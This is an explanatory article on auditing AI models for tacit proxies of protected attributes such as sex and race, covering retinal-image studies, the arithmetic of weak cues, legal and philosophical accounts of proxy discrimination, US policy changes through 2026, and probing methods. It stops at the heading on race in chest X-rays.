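# Auditing AI models for proxies hidden in cues that people cannot name

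## What tacit cues, proxies and shortcuts are

An audit for hidden proxies checks whether an AI model's decisions rely on signals that stand in for race, sex, age or another trait that should not count, when nobody can say what the signals are. The best-studied example uses photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) trained a model to tell men's retinas from women's, using 173,819 photographs from 84,743 people. The model was right 86.5% of the time on new photographs from the same collection. Eye doctors cannot do this. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) showed 26 ophthalmologists pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and asked them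 to pick the man's. They were right 51.62% of the time, which is not statistically different from chance, and 31 people who had never studied a retina did just as well.

Clinics don't need photographs to learn a patient's sex, and Korot and colleagues say the task has no clinical use. The result matters because a model built for another purpose, such as estimating heart risk from the same photographs, could pick up the same signal, and neither its builders nor the doctors reading its output would notice.

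### Cues that nobody can state

The retinal models, which take in pixels and output "male" or "female", are integrated models. An integrated model goes from raw input (an image, a text, a stream of sensor data) to a decision without a list of human-chosen features in between. In the older approach, people first decide what to measure, so anyone can read the list of measurements and argue about it. For example, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, took 42 measurements from each retinal photograph and fed them into a regression. The measurements included the angles of the main blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the colour at nine spots.

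A tacit cue is a signal in the input that a model uses and that neither its builders nor experts in the field can state. Whatever separates men's retinas from women's was entirely tacit when models first detected it, and much of it still is. Classifiers like these are usually measured by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model that Korot and colleagues trained has an AUC of 0.93, so it scores a random woman's retinal photograph as more female than a random man's 93 times in 100. The 42 hand measurements reach about 0.80. The best integrated model that Yamashita and colleagues cite reaches 0.97, and they write that the features behind such performance remain elusive. The 0.80 and 0.97 come from different populations, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of what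 people have yet to name.

The doctors' test, picking the man from a random pair, has the same form as an AUC, so their score is equivalent to an AUC of about 0.52. Delavari and colleagues' own model did much worse than the other models, with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73 on two sets of photographs. It had fewer than 5,000 images to work with, all of healthy eyes. That was enough to beat the specialists, but a model needs much more data to read sex from a retina well.

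Models can predict a person's sex from the front of the eye as well as from the retina. In *Investigating the capability of deep learning models to predict age*, Balal, Cox and colleagues (2025) reported AUCs for sex of 0.88 from images of rings of light reflected off the cornea, 0.81 from ordinary external photographs and 0.73 from cross-sectional scans. Other researchers have used models to predict patients' recorded race from X-rays.

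People have tacit knowledge too. The phrase comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". We can recognise a face in a crowd, for example, without being able to say how. Polanyi's earlier book *Personal Knowledge* (1958) describes a medical student learning to read chest X-rays. At first the student sees only ribs and blotches, and the teacher seems to be describing things that aren't there. After some weeks the student sees them too, without ever being given a rule. It would therefore be odd to condemn a model merely because its cues are hard to state, since radiologists rely on such cues as well. But auditors can test a model more thoroughly than they could test a radiologist, by running it thousands of times on altered inputs and examining its internals.

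### Why striking out the attribute fails

A protected attribute is a trait that law or ethics restricts as a basis for decisions. United States law protects race, sex, religion, disability and place of birth, among others, so a lender there may not reject an applicant for being a woman. The obvious precaution, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, is to remove protected attributes from the model's inputs. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text for Stanford's MSE 125, describes this as the easiest check to do and the hardest to defend.

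The check cannot be applied to an integrated model. Balal and colleagues' models, for example, take in images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 brightness values. None of these values is labelled "sex", and deleting any one of them changes nothing.

The check also fails where a list does exist, because other inputs can act as proxies. A proxy is a cue that stands in for a protected attribute, as a zip code can stand in for race where neighbourhoods are segregated (scholars disagree about exactly when a cue counts as a proxy). Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in the *Classification* chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, give the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which in the United States had a small correlation with being female. One visit is almost no help in guessing a person's sex, but a whole browsing history contains many such clues, which together allow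 a good guess. Barocas and colleagues argue that a protected attribute is generally redundant in a large set of inputs, so if builders remove it from a model that was using it, training will draw the same information from the remaining inputs and produce essentially the same model.

Their other example is an imaginary start-up that predicts income from DNA. Its model needs no gene for salary, because DNA carries information about ancestry, and ancestry correlates with income in countries such as the United States. The model therefore ends up classifying people by ancestry, although nobody designed it to. Deleting a few genetic markers would not prevent this, because the information is spread across the genome.

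Statisticians have long known this mechanism as omitted variable bias. Suppose past decisions followed a legitimate feature *x* with weight *b* and a protected attribute *a* with weight *c*. A linear model refitted without *a* gives *x* a weight of *b* + *cs*, where *s* is the slope that predicts *a* from *x*. For example, if *x* is years of unbroken employment, which is more common among men, and past decisions favoured men, the new model puts more weight on unbroken employment than the job warrants. This disadvantages women with career gaps. *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi, 2019) reaches the counter-intuitive conclusion that the attribute should be kept in during training, so that its effect is not shifted onto other features, and then held at the same value for everybody when the model makes decisions. The paper's guarantees cover models in which the attribute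 enters separately from everything else, but an image whose pixels already contain the attribute does not allow that separation.

Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, accept that leaving the attribute out does not guarantee fairness, but show that it can narrow the gap between groups without necessarily reducing accuracy. Part of the reason is that decisions depend on a cut-off. A logistic regression that includes sex moves every woman's score by a fixed amount (on its internal scale), and if many women have scores close to the cut-off, a modest shift changes many decisions. The gap in decisions can then exceed the gap in the data. In a real scheme that assigned unemployed people to job training, Höltgen and Oliver found that a model without the attribute would have worked as well and treated the groups more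 equally. This is a decent argument for dropping the attribute when it has its own column in the data, but it offers little help to someone auditing a model whose only input is a photograph.

### How weak cues add up

The Pinterest example has a simple mathematical form. Take a cue whose values follow a bell curve in each of two groups, with the same spread, and let *d* be the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Draw one person from each group. The difference between their values has an average of *d* and a standard deviation of √2, so the chance that the person from the higher group scores higher is

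AUC = Φ(*d*/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) contains the same formula. For *d* = 0.5 it gives an AUC of about 0.64. Someone guessing group membership from that cue alone, with groups of equal size, would be right 60% of the time. Few auditors would call it a proxy.

If the cues are independent, their squared distances add. This follows from the general expression for separation in several dimensions in *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (2020). Ten independent cues of strength 0.5 therefore have a joint *d* of 0.5 × √10 ≈ 1.58.

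| Independent cues, each with *d* = 0.5 | Joint *d* | AUC | Correct guesses, equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 60% |
| 5 | 1.12 | 0.79 | 71% |
| 10 | 1.58 | 0.87 | 79% |
| 20 | 2.24 | 0.94 | 87% |

About 17 such cues would match the 0.93 that Korot and colleagues obtained from retinas. A photograph has room for far more than 17.

Real measurements roughly fit this pattern. On the scale that Yamashita and colleagues built from their 42 measurements, men averaged 0.35 and women 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.23 in each group. That is a joint *d* of 1.26, for which the formula gives an AUC of 0.81, close to the reported figure. Forty-two independent cues with a *d* of only 0.19 each could produce the same joint *d*, and each cue alone would have an AUC of 0.55.

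Independence is a strong assumption. The colours of neighbouring patches of retina are correlated, and cues with overlapping information add less. If every pair of the ten cues has a correlation of 0.3, and all ten predict in the same direction, the joint AUC drops from 0.87 to 0.72.

But correlation can also help the model, and this is the more awkward case for an auditor. For two cues with correlation *ρ*,

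*d*² = (*d*₁² + *d*₂² − 2*ρd*₁*d*₂) / (1 − *ρ*²).

Suppose the first cue is the brightness of one patch of the retina, with *d*₁ = 0.5, and the second is the overall exposure of the photograph, which is unrelated to sex, so *d*₂ = 0. If the two correlate at 0.8, the joint *d* is 0.83 and the AUC rises from 0.64 to 0.72, because the model can use the exposure to subtract noise from the patch's brightness. An auditor who tested inputs one at a time would have cleared the exposure.

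### Two different faults

Using a cue that stands in for a protected attribute is wrong in at least some decisions about people. A cue can also be unreliable. A shortcut is a cue that predicts well in the training data through an accidental association and fails when that association breaks. The term took hold with *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), in which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argued that many seemingly separate failures of deep learning were symptoms of one problem. They defined shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions such as real-world use. Auditors often use the word for the cue that such a rule relies on.

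Models for detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays are a well-known case. In 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and colleagues showed that such models used medical devices in view and the markers that radiographers place in the image to tell left from right. A left-right marker can predict infection only through an accident of how the images were assembled. According to slides published by the National Academies, the models in six published papers and hundreds of related models had learned such shortcuts.

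Shortcuts and proxies need different fixes. Adding images from more hospitals will tend to break the link between the marker and the diagnosis, so a model trained on them is less likely to rely on the marker. More data will not break the link between a person's retina and their sex, and will probably make the model better at inferring sex. A model that uses a reliable proxy may also pass every accuracy test its builders run.

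One cue can have both faults, as the retinal cue shows. When Korot and colleagues tested their model on photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, its accuracy in predicting sex fell from 86.5% to 78.6%. The hospital used a different camera, but accuracy was still 85.4% in eyes without disease of the fovea, the small central pit of the retina. In eyes with such disease it was 69.4%, though both samples were small (144 and 108 photographs). A heart-risk model that relied on this cue would sort patients by sex without its users being told, and it could put about three in ten of those with foveal disease into the wrong group.

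Whether a feature is a proxy can also depend on the population. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, imagines a feature that is uncorrelated with a protected attribute in the world as a whole, strongly correlated with it in the United States, uncorrelated in Georgia and strongly correlated in Atlanta. An auditor therefore has to test on people from the place where the model will be used.

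### The order of an audit

Tschantz also points out that the word "proxy" is ambiguous. "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" describes the world, while "the credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race" describes a model. The first concerns presence, which means that the attribute can be recovered from the input or from the model's internal features. Sex is present in a retinal photograph whether or not any particular model uses it. The second concerns reliance, which means that the model's decisions would change if the information about the attribute were removed. A heart-risk model relies on sex if its scores change when someone removes the traces of sex from the photographs.

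Proxies are easy to find in a model's input. Tschantz warns that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and accuse a great many features of having the capacity to stand in for something, and the arithmetic of weak cues suggests that images would contain many such features. Showing that a model relies on a proxy is harder, and the finding is more serious. It makes sense to test first whether the proxy is present, because a model cannot rely on information that its input does not contain. But a failed search may mean only that the classifier used was too weak, as the ophthalmologists were.

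An audit then runs in this order:

1. Decide which cues would be illegitimate for the decision at hand, before looking at what the model does.
2. Test whether the protected attribute is present in the input or in the model's internal features.
3. Test whether the model's decisions rely on it, or on a shortcut.
4. Find out what the cue is, as far as anyone can.
5. Decide whether to remove the cue, replace the model, keep it with a justification or withdraw it from use.

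## Deciding which cues are illegitimate

Before starting an audit, auditors need a standard for distinguishing cues that stand in for a protected attribute from cues that merely correlate with one. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists define this distinction differently.

In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2025) uses three letters to set out the disagreement. P is the cue that may be a proxy, S is the protected attribute (American courts call some such traits "suspect"), and T is the target, the outcome the model predicts, such as loan repayment. The question is when P is a proxy for S in a model that uses P to predict T.

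If P counts as a proxy whenever it correlates strongly with S, we still have to decide how strong the correlation must be and whether it must hold in both directions. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* shows why. A hiring model, loosely based on a real one, marks down graduates of certain women's colleges. Nearly all of those graduates are women, but most women went to college somewhere else or not at all.

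Hellman tests more demanding definitions of a proxy on two imaginary cases. In the Facebook case, the law forbids life insurers to use genetic information. An insurer's model uses none, but it does use whether a customer belongs to a Facebook support group for people with a particular genetic disease. In the redlining case, named after the old practice of refusing to lend in mostly Black districts, a bank trains a model on data with no record of race, and the model uses postcodes (zip codes) to predict repayment. The bank then turns away a disproportionate number of Black and Latino applicants, though nobody planned this. Most people will probably feel that both models use proxies, but it is surprisingly hard to find a definition that covers both.

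### Four accounts and where they fail

*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) gives a statistical account, in which P is a proxy when it helps to predict T because of its link with S. To test this, an auditor adds S to the model and checks whether P still improves the prediction. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of people with a certain gene variant claim early on their life insurance, against 10% of everyone else, whether or not they belong to the support group. Suppose also that 60% of the group's members carry the variant, against 5% of non-members. Members will then claim at a rate of 22% and non-members at 11%, so an insurer using a model without genetic data will charge members more. Once the genetic data is added, membership no longer improves the prediction, so it was a proxy for the variant.

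A cue can correlate with two attributes but be a proxy for only one of them. In Prince and Schwarcz's original version of the case, the Facebook group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. Higher premiums for its members would fall disproportionately on Black customers. But membership would predict claims just as well after the insurer controlled for race, provided that variables such as income or access to healthcare explain any racial difference in life expectancy. Prince and Schwarcz conclude that membership is a proxy for genetic information and probably not for race.

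The redlining case gives the statistical account more trouble. Suppose that default rates in two postcodes look like this (the figures are again invented):

| | Black borrowers | White borrowers | All borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode A (80% Black) | 10% | 8% | 9.6% |
| Postcode B (20% Black) | 7% | 5% | 5.4% |

The overall gap between the postcodes is 4.2 percentage points. Among borrowers of the same race it is still 3 points, because postcodes also track wealth and income. Controlling for race removes less than a third of the gap. Hellman reads Prince and Schwarcz as requiring that P predict T *only* through S. On that reading, the postcode is not a proxy for race.

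Their own wording is looser, requiring that the usefulness of P derive "at least in part" from its effect on the protected group. The postcode then counts as a proxy, but so do many other cues, since a cue that correlates with S will usually lose some predictive power when S enters the model. An auditor who adopts the looser wording needs a threshold, such as a loss of a quarter or a half, and should set it before seeing the results. The auditor can run the same test on a tacit cue by substituting the model's whole score for P. But a score that blends many cues will rarely lose all its predictive power, so almost every integrated model would pass under the strict wording.

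Prince and Schwarcz also explain when to expect proxies of this kind. The risk is greatest when S itself causes T, as genes cause disease, and the model lacks a more direct measure of the cause. It is lowest when S predicts T only because it stands for something else that the builders could measure. For example, if sex predicts job performance only because fewer women in the data hold a certain degree, a model with data on who holds the degree would gain little accuracy by inferring sex. So one remedy for an unwanted proxy is to collect better data on whatever S stands for. This won't work for genes, because they cause the disease themselves.

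On the historical account, in a version that Hellman once proposed and then criticised, P is a proxy for S if the two correlate because of past discrimination or injustice. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson holds a similar view in *The Hard Proxy Problem* (2025). As Hellman reports it, a decision-maker's use of a feature counts as using a proxy if it picks out the people it does because of a chain of causes that began with discrimination against their group. The historical account handles redlining well, since past housing discrimination helps to explain who lives where, but it handles the Facebook case badly. People with a genetic disease would want each other's company even in a perfectly just society, and membership of their support group would still reveal their genes to an insurer.

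Johnson does not require any present correlation between P and S, and calls the focus on correlation a red herring. This is demanding for an auditor, because no statistical test could then clear a cue. The account also gives mixed results for cues in the body. Discrimination did not make men's and women's retinas differ, but if a model learned from past decisions that favoured men, and used the retina to continue them, the chain would still begin with discrimination. The auditor would have to investigate the origins of both the cue and the training labels.

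The intentional account comes from the US Supreme Court. Massachusetts gave military veterans a lifelong preference for civil service jobs when, by Hellman's figures, 97.7% of veterans were men. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Court declined to treat this as sex discrimination because there was no evidence that legislators had adopted the preference "because of" its effect on women and not merely "in spite of" it. Under this test, P is a proxy for S only if someone chose P in order to select by S. Neither of Hellman's cases meets this test, and almost nothing that a model finds by itself would. An audit makes little difference, because a company that learns of a proxy and keeps it for its accuracy is still acting "in spite of" the effect.

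*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines proxy use in a way that a program can check. A model uses a proxy for S if one of its intermediate computations is strongly associated with S and changing the result of that computation can change the model's output. The paper's example is a town with two mostly white postcodes and two mostly Black ones. A bank that lends only in the white postcodes is using a proxy for race. A bank that lends in one white and one Black postcode is not, even though it could have inferred race from the same information. A third bank disguises its use of race by lending in the white postcodes and also making offers to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and will probably decline. Its offers no longer correlate with race, so an auditor who compared approval rates would find no disparity. This is still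 proxy use under the paper's definition, because the program sorts applicants into white and Black postcodes before making its decision.

They require the computation to predict S and S to predict the computation. Otherwise an entire retinal photograph would count as a proxy for sex because sex can be predicted from it, and so would the combined inputs of most other models. Their basic definition requires perfect prediction in both directions, which they consider too strict for practical use. Neither of Hellman's cases would meet it. A lower threshold can include both, although it might miss the Facebook case if only a few carriers of the variant join the group. A threshold low enough to include the Facebook case even then would probably also make the BRCA group a proxy for race, contrary to Prince and Schwarcz.

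Datta and colleagues can tolerate false alarms because they leave the final judgement to people. Their definition includes a "normative judgement oracle", their term for whoever decides whether a given proxy use is acceptable. They point out that American law does not treat voluntary traits such as hairstyle as proxies, even where these correlate highly with race, and that a business need can excuse some proxies. Leaving this judgement to people is sensible, but the auditor still needs a standard for deciding which of the flagged uses are illegitimate. The search also requires access to the program. They tested it on decision trees, random forests and logistic regression, whose steps are much easier to separate than those of an integrated model.

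### What the word "proxy" is for

Hellman thinks it is a mistake to search for a correct description of proxies. People use "proxy" for statistical, historical and intentional links, and she sees no way to choose among these uses by describing them more carefully. When people ask whether the Facebook group is a proxy for a gene, they are asking whether to treat a surcharge on the group as if it were a surcharge on the gene. To call P a proxy for S, in the sense that matters, is to say "treat P as if it were S". A decision that relies on P must then meet the same high standard of justification as one that relies on S. Some decisions will meet it, so using a proxy is not always wrong.

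Whether to treat P as S depends on two further contested questions. The first is what discrimination is. Hellman imagines a manager, Jack, who sincerely rejects race as a consideration but unconsciously rates a Black candidate, Jamal, as less qualified because of his race. If discrimination depends on the reasons people think they have, Jack has not discriminated by race. A model has no such reasons, so on this view it uses proxies only when someone tells it to. If discrimination depends on what caused the decision, Jack has discriminated, and the statistical, historical and intentional accounts all remain possible.

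The other question is why the law protects S at all. Hellman answers that treating people differently by race or sex is especially likely to demean them. She concludes that graduation from Wellesley, a women's college, is a proxy for sex, because rejecting its graduates expresses much the same thing as rejecting women. A university's preference for students whose parents have no degree is not a proxy for race, even if the university adopted it to admit more Black and Latino students. Postcodes are less clear. Refusing loans by district has a racial meaning because of the well-known history of redlining, so it is plausible to treat postcode as a proxy for race.

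Her answer does not work well for tacit cues. A scatter of pixels that nobody can name has no social meaning, so it is hard to see how a decision based on it could demean anyone until somebody identifies it. Prince and Schwarcz start from different purposes: sharing risk across society, not discouraging valuable behaviour, limiting the effects of past discrimination and preventing stereotyping. If the law protects genetic information so that people will not be afraid to take genetic tests, a model that infers the result from an unnamed cue defeats that purpose as much as one that reads it from a file. Prince and Schwarcz argue that a law forbidding the use of a truly predictive trait aims mainly to prevent certain outcomes, and that how they come about is secondary. An auditor of integrated models has good reason to start from outcomes too, because the social meaning of a tacit cue is usually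 unavailable.

The strength of a proxy may also matter. *Learning to Discriminate*, which concerns criminal sentencing, argues that on some explanations of why discrimination is wrong, a machine-learning tool with a perfect proxy for race would probably be worse than a traditional tool with an imperfect one. If so, the high AUCs of models that predict sex from retinal images make proxy discrimination a more serious concern, and leaving sex out of a model's inputs does not excuse it.

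Johnson takes the opposite view from Hellman. She thinks there is a fact about whether a cue is "meaningfully about" a protected group, and that a theory can describe this fact without first settling what anyone ought to do. But her method relies on moral reactions to examples. She treats the feeling that a case is dubious as fallible evidence of a robust link to the group. Hellman replies that these reactions may depend on whether P ought to be treated as S, in which case the theory is a moral one. The reply is good, but it doesn't rule out the historical link, because historians can determine whether housing discrimination shaped a district, and people who disagree about morality can accept their answer. The Facebook case is a better reason to side with Hellman, since it looks objectionable even though no history of injustice lies behind the link.

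People also disagree about whether some cues are proxies (P) for a protected trait (S) or part of the trait itself. As Hellman describes it, the philosopher Lily Hu argues that some traits that correlate with being Black are part of what it means socially to be Black, so a model that uses them uses race itself. Similarly, if an employer rejects wheelchair users, using a wheelchair could be a proxy for disability or an aspect of it. Hellman's approach makes this question less urgent, because an auditor who would treat the cue as disability in either case need not decide which it is. But according to *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, every approach to defining a racial proxy assumes something about how race and the proxy are related, and these assumptions can have far-reaching effects on how people build and regulate models.

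### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law offers two main ways to challenge a decision as discriminatory. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, either openly or through a stand-in chosen for that purpose. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral practice harms one group more than others without sufficient justification, regardless of intent. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), for instance, a company's high-school diploma requirement shut Black employees out of jobs for which, according to Datta and colleagues, the diploma had little to do with competence.

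Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, allows both kinds of claim. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, a report for Courthouse News Service, describes how a disparate-impact case has traditionally gone:

1. The worker shows that a specific policy causes a significant statistical disparity.
2. The employer shows that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose. Lawyers call this defence business necessity.
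3. The worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists, meaning another policy or model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap between groups.

*Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, by Fagan, gives a toy example from lending. A bank is not allowed to reject applicants for being divorced. Its model predicts default from a change of surname and the number of joint bank accounts. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, both lose all their predictive power, which shows that they were proxies for divorce. The statistician then finds that military service, which is unrelated to marital status in this example, predicts default just as well, so the bank can use it in place of the two proxies without losing accuracy. Real alternatives are usually somewhat less accurate, and Fagan suggests that lawmakers could cap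 how much proxy power a model may have. He would leave the search for alternatives to plaintiffs, provided they can get the data for testing.

Disparate-impact law is well suited to tacit cues because the plaintiff does not have to say what the cue is. The Supreme Court applied it to subjective human judgement in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988). Clara Watson, a Black bank employee in Texas, applied for four promotions, and white candidates got all of them. The bank had no precise formal criteria and relied on its supervisors' judgement. The Court held that plaintiffs can challenge such decisions for disparate impact, just as they can challenge written tests and diploma requirements. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor pointed out that an employer could otherwise protect a discriminatory test by combining it with an interview.

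Watson still required workers to identify which practice had caused the disparity. In 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII and partly eased this requirement. If the elements of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, a court may treat the whole process as one practice. An integrated model seems likely to qualify, so a claimant could challenge the model as a whole without first working out which pixels mattered.

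European Union law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute, and the law generally allows it only under specific exceptions. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage. An employer or lender can justify such a rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

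EU law draws a similar distinction to American law, but direct discrimination does not require intent to discriminate. In *Dekker* (1990) the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused for that reason. The employer's motive was financial, which made no difference, though it might have under *Feeney*. A looser link to a protected trait can also be enough. In *CHEZ* (2015) an electricity company had hung its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district of a Bulgarian town. The Court said this could be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons connected with the ethnic origin of most residents, even though the complainant, a local shopkeeper, was not Roma.

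*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) applies this body of law to algorithms. It proposes tests of "proxy capacity" and "proxy use", which roughly match the difference between presence and reliance, for identifying direct discrimination. The classification matters to a company because it usually cannot defend a model that discriminates directly by showing that the model is accurate and useful.

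### US federal policy in late 2026

Since April 2025, the Trump administration has withdrawn much of the federal government's support for disparate-impact claims. Executive Order 14281, signed that month, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Federal Register, 2025). The order called the theory a "pernicious movement" that endangers equal treatment under the law (HR Dive). It also directed all agencies to give enforcing it a low priority.

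On 29 July 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi sent federal agencies a memorandum about proxies, with guidance for universities and other recipients of federal money. According to the central passage, which Hellman quotes, neutral criteria such as "lived experience" or geographic targeting break federal law if an institution designs or applies them with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people by protected characteristics. This matches the intentional account, under which a university that favours certain districts in order to admit more Black students is using a proxy, but a bank whose model came to use the same districts without anyone intending it is not. The memorandum also creates a risk for companies that respond to an audit. If a company replaces a model expressly to help a protected group, someone may argue that the new criteria are the unlawful proxy. It is safer for the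 company to show that the old cue was unreliable or unnecessary for the job.

The largest formal changes concern Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour and national origin in programmes that receive federal money. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations, without taking public comments according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. Other departments followed in 2026. The law firm Ogletree Deakins lists final rules at Transportation, Agriculture and Labor in June and July, and the U.S. Department of Education's *US Department of Education Removes Disparate Impact Title VI Regulations* (2026) announced another in July. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports that the health department has done the same, which matters for medical models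 because so many hospitals take federal money. The Supreme Court had already ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals could not sue to enforce such regulations. Once an agency repeals its rule, a patient who suspects that a hospital's model disadvantages Black people by accident has no disparate-impact claim under Title VI.

Employment law has changed less, because disparate impact is written into the statute. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) guidelines on Title VII were unconstitutional. It said disparate-impact liability should reach only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Knappenberger reports that the office proposed three limits. An employer would need to show only that a practice is rational,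 convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. A worker would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, and that an equally effective alternative exists. Almost any model with some predictive accuracy would pass the employer's part of that test, whichever cues it used.

The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts. The EEOC, which enforces Title VII, has moved in the same direction. It voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on job applicants' criminal records, Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. It has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintentional discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

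Employers can still face disparate-impact claims under Title VII and under state and local law despite the federal actions, according to HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026). Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What’s Next?* adds that unequal results can still serve as evidence in intentional-discrimination cases. Credit has its own statute and regulations. An auditor in the United States can't use current federal enforcement policy as the standard, because a model may be in use for years and in several states, and private claimants can bring cases that federal agencies would not.

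### Applying the accounts to four cues

An auditor can write down the standard before running any tests. It should name the decision, the attribute, the outcome to be predicted and the people the model will be used on, then state which account of a proxy applies and why. Where the accounts disagree, it makes sense to record the result under each, because a court, a regulator and an ethics board may each want a different one.

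Four cues show how much depends on these choices. A postcode is a familiar proxy. Some developers claim their software can infer personality from a photograph of a face, and an employer might use the score to rank applicants. A scanner's signature, the trace that a machine's make and settings leave in its images, can predict disease merely because one machine was in a ward for sicker patients. The signature is then a shortcut, but it can also carry information about race or wealth if different groups attend hospitals with different equipment. A retina that looks old gives some indication of a person's age, which justifies checking their heart but not refusing them a job.

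The last column applies Hellman's question of whether to treat the cue as if it were the attribute. Only the answer for postcodes is hers.

| Cue, decision and attribute | Statistical: does it predict only through S? | Historical: does the link come from past discrimination? | Intentional: did someone choose it because of S? | Datta and colleagues: is it associated with S, and does it affect the output? | Treat it as S? |
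|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode in lending (race) | No; it also tracks wealth and income | Yes, through housing discrimination | Only if the lender meant to select by race | Yes, if the model groups postcodes in a way that tracks race | Plausibly, but a close case |
| Personality score from a face in hiring (race or sex) | Yes, if it predicts nothing among people of the same race and sex | Yes, if the model learned from biased hiring or ratings | Only if the employer meant to select by race or sex | Yes, if scores differ by group and affect the ranking | Yes, if the score mainly reflects racial or sexual features of the face |
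| Scanner's signature in diagnosis (race) | No, if it predicts only because sicker patients used one machine | Possibly, if past segregation explains who attends which hospital | Very unlikely | Only if scanner and race are associated among the patients concerned | Usually not, but it may still be an unsafe shortcut |
| Retina that looks old (age) | Not if it also reveals disease beyond what age predicts | Not for heart risk; yes for hiring if the model learned from bias against older workers | Only if someone meant to select by age | Yes, if the model uses it | Not for heart risk; yes for hiring |

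## Testing whether a protected attribute can be read from the input

Once the auditor has written down which attributes matter, the next step is to test whether they are present in what the model takes in. For images, the work runs in this order:

1. Train a probe (a small classifier) to predict the attribute from the raw input, and another to predict it from the model's internal features.
2. Test the probe on data from somewhere else.
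3. Ask experts to predict the attribute from the same data.
4. List the suspected explanations and see how well each one predicts the attribute by itself.
5. Filter, crop and mask the input to find out where the signal is.

Auditors can adapt these steps to other inputs, from pathology slides to anonymised résumés, but the best worked example is race in chest X-rays.

### How to train a probe

A neural network converts its input into lists of numbers, one list per layer, and its last step turns the final list into a decision. To probe a layer, the auditor runs labelled cases through the model, records the layer's numbers for each case and trains a classifier to predict the attribute from them. The model itself stays frozen, so the training can't add information that was not already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner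 workings of neural networks, give the formula for a linear probe:

*ŷ* = *g*(*Wh* + *b*).

Here *h* is the layer's list of numbers, *W* and *b* are weights the probe learns, and *g* turns the resulting score into a prediction. A linear probe can only take weighted sums, while a probe with extra layers can find more complicated patterns.

The raw input and the internal features need separate probes because a network can lose information about an attribute between its input and its last layer but cannot add any. In principle, a probe of the raw input measures the most that any model could extract, and a probe of the internal features measures how much of that this model has kept.

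A high score can be misleading because a flexible probe may succeed by memorising. John Hewitt and Percy Liang therefore proposed also training the same probe on random labels. Barez and colleagues call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity. If a probe is right 85% of the time on real labels and 80% on random ones, most of its success comes from its own capacity to memorise. Barez and colleagues also advise comparing the result with that of a probe trained on random features.

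The probe may also be detecting something correlated with the attribute, a problem that *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses for language models. If most Black patients in a collection attended one hospital, a probe for race might be detecting that hospital's equipment. A control with random labels would not reveal this. *Excess Separability* (2026), which concerns language models that have seen their test questions in training, adds a control that would. It compares the probe with the strongest classifier that can be built from the surface differences between the two groups. For X-rays, that classifier would receive the machine, the view and the ward, but not the image.

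### Race in chest X-rays

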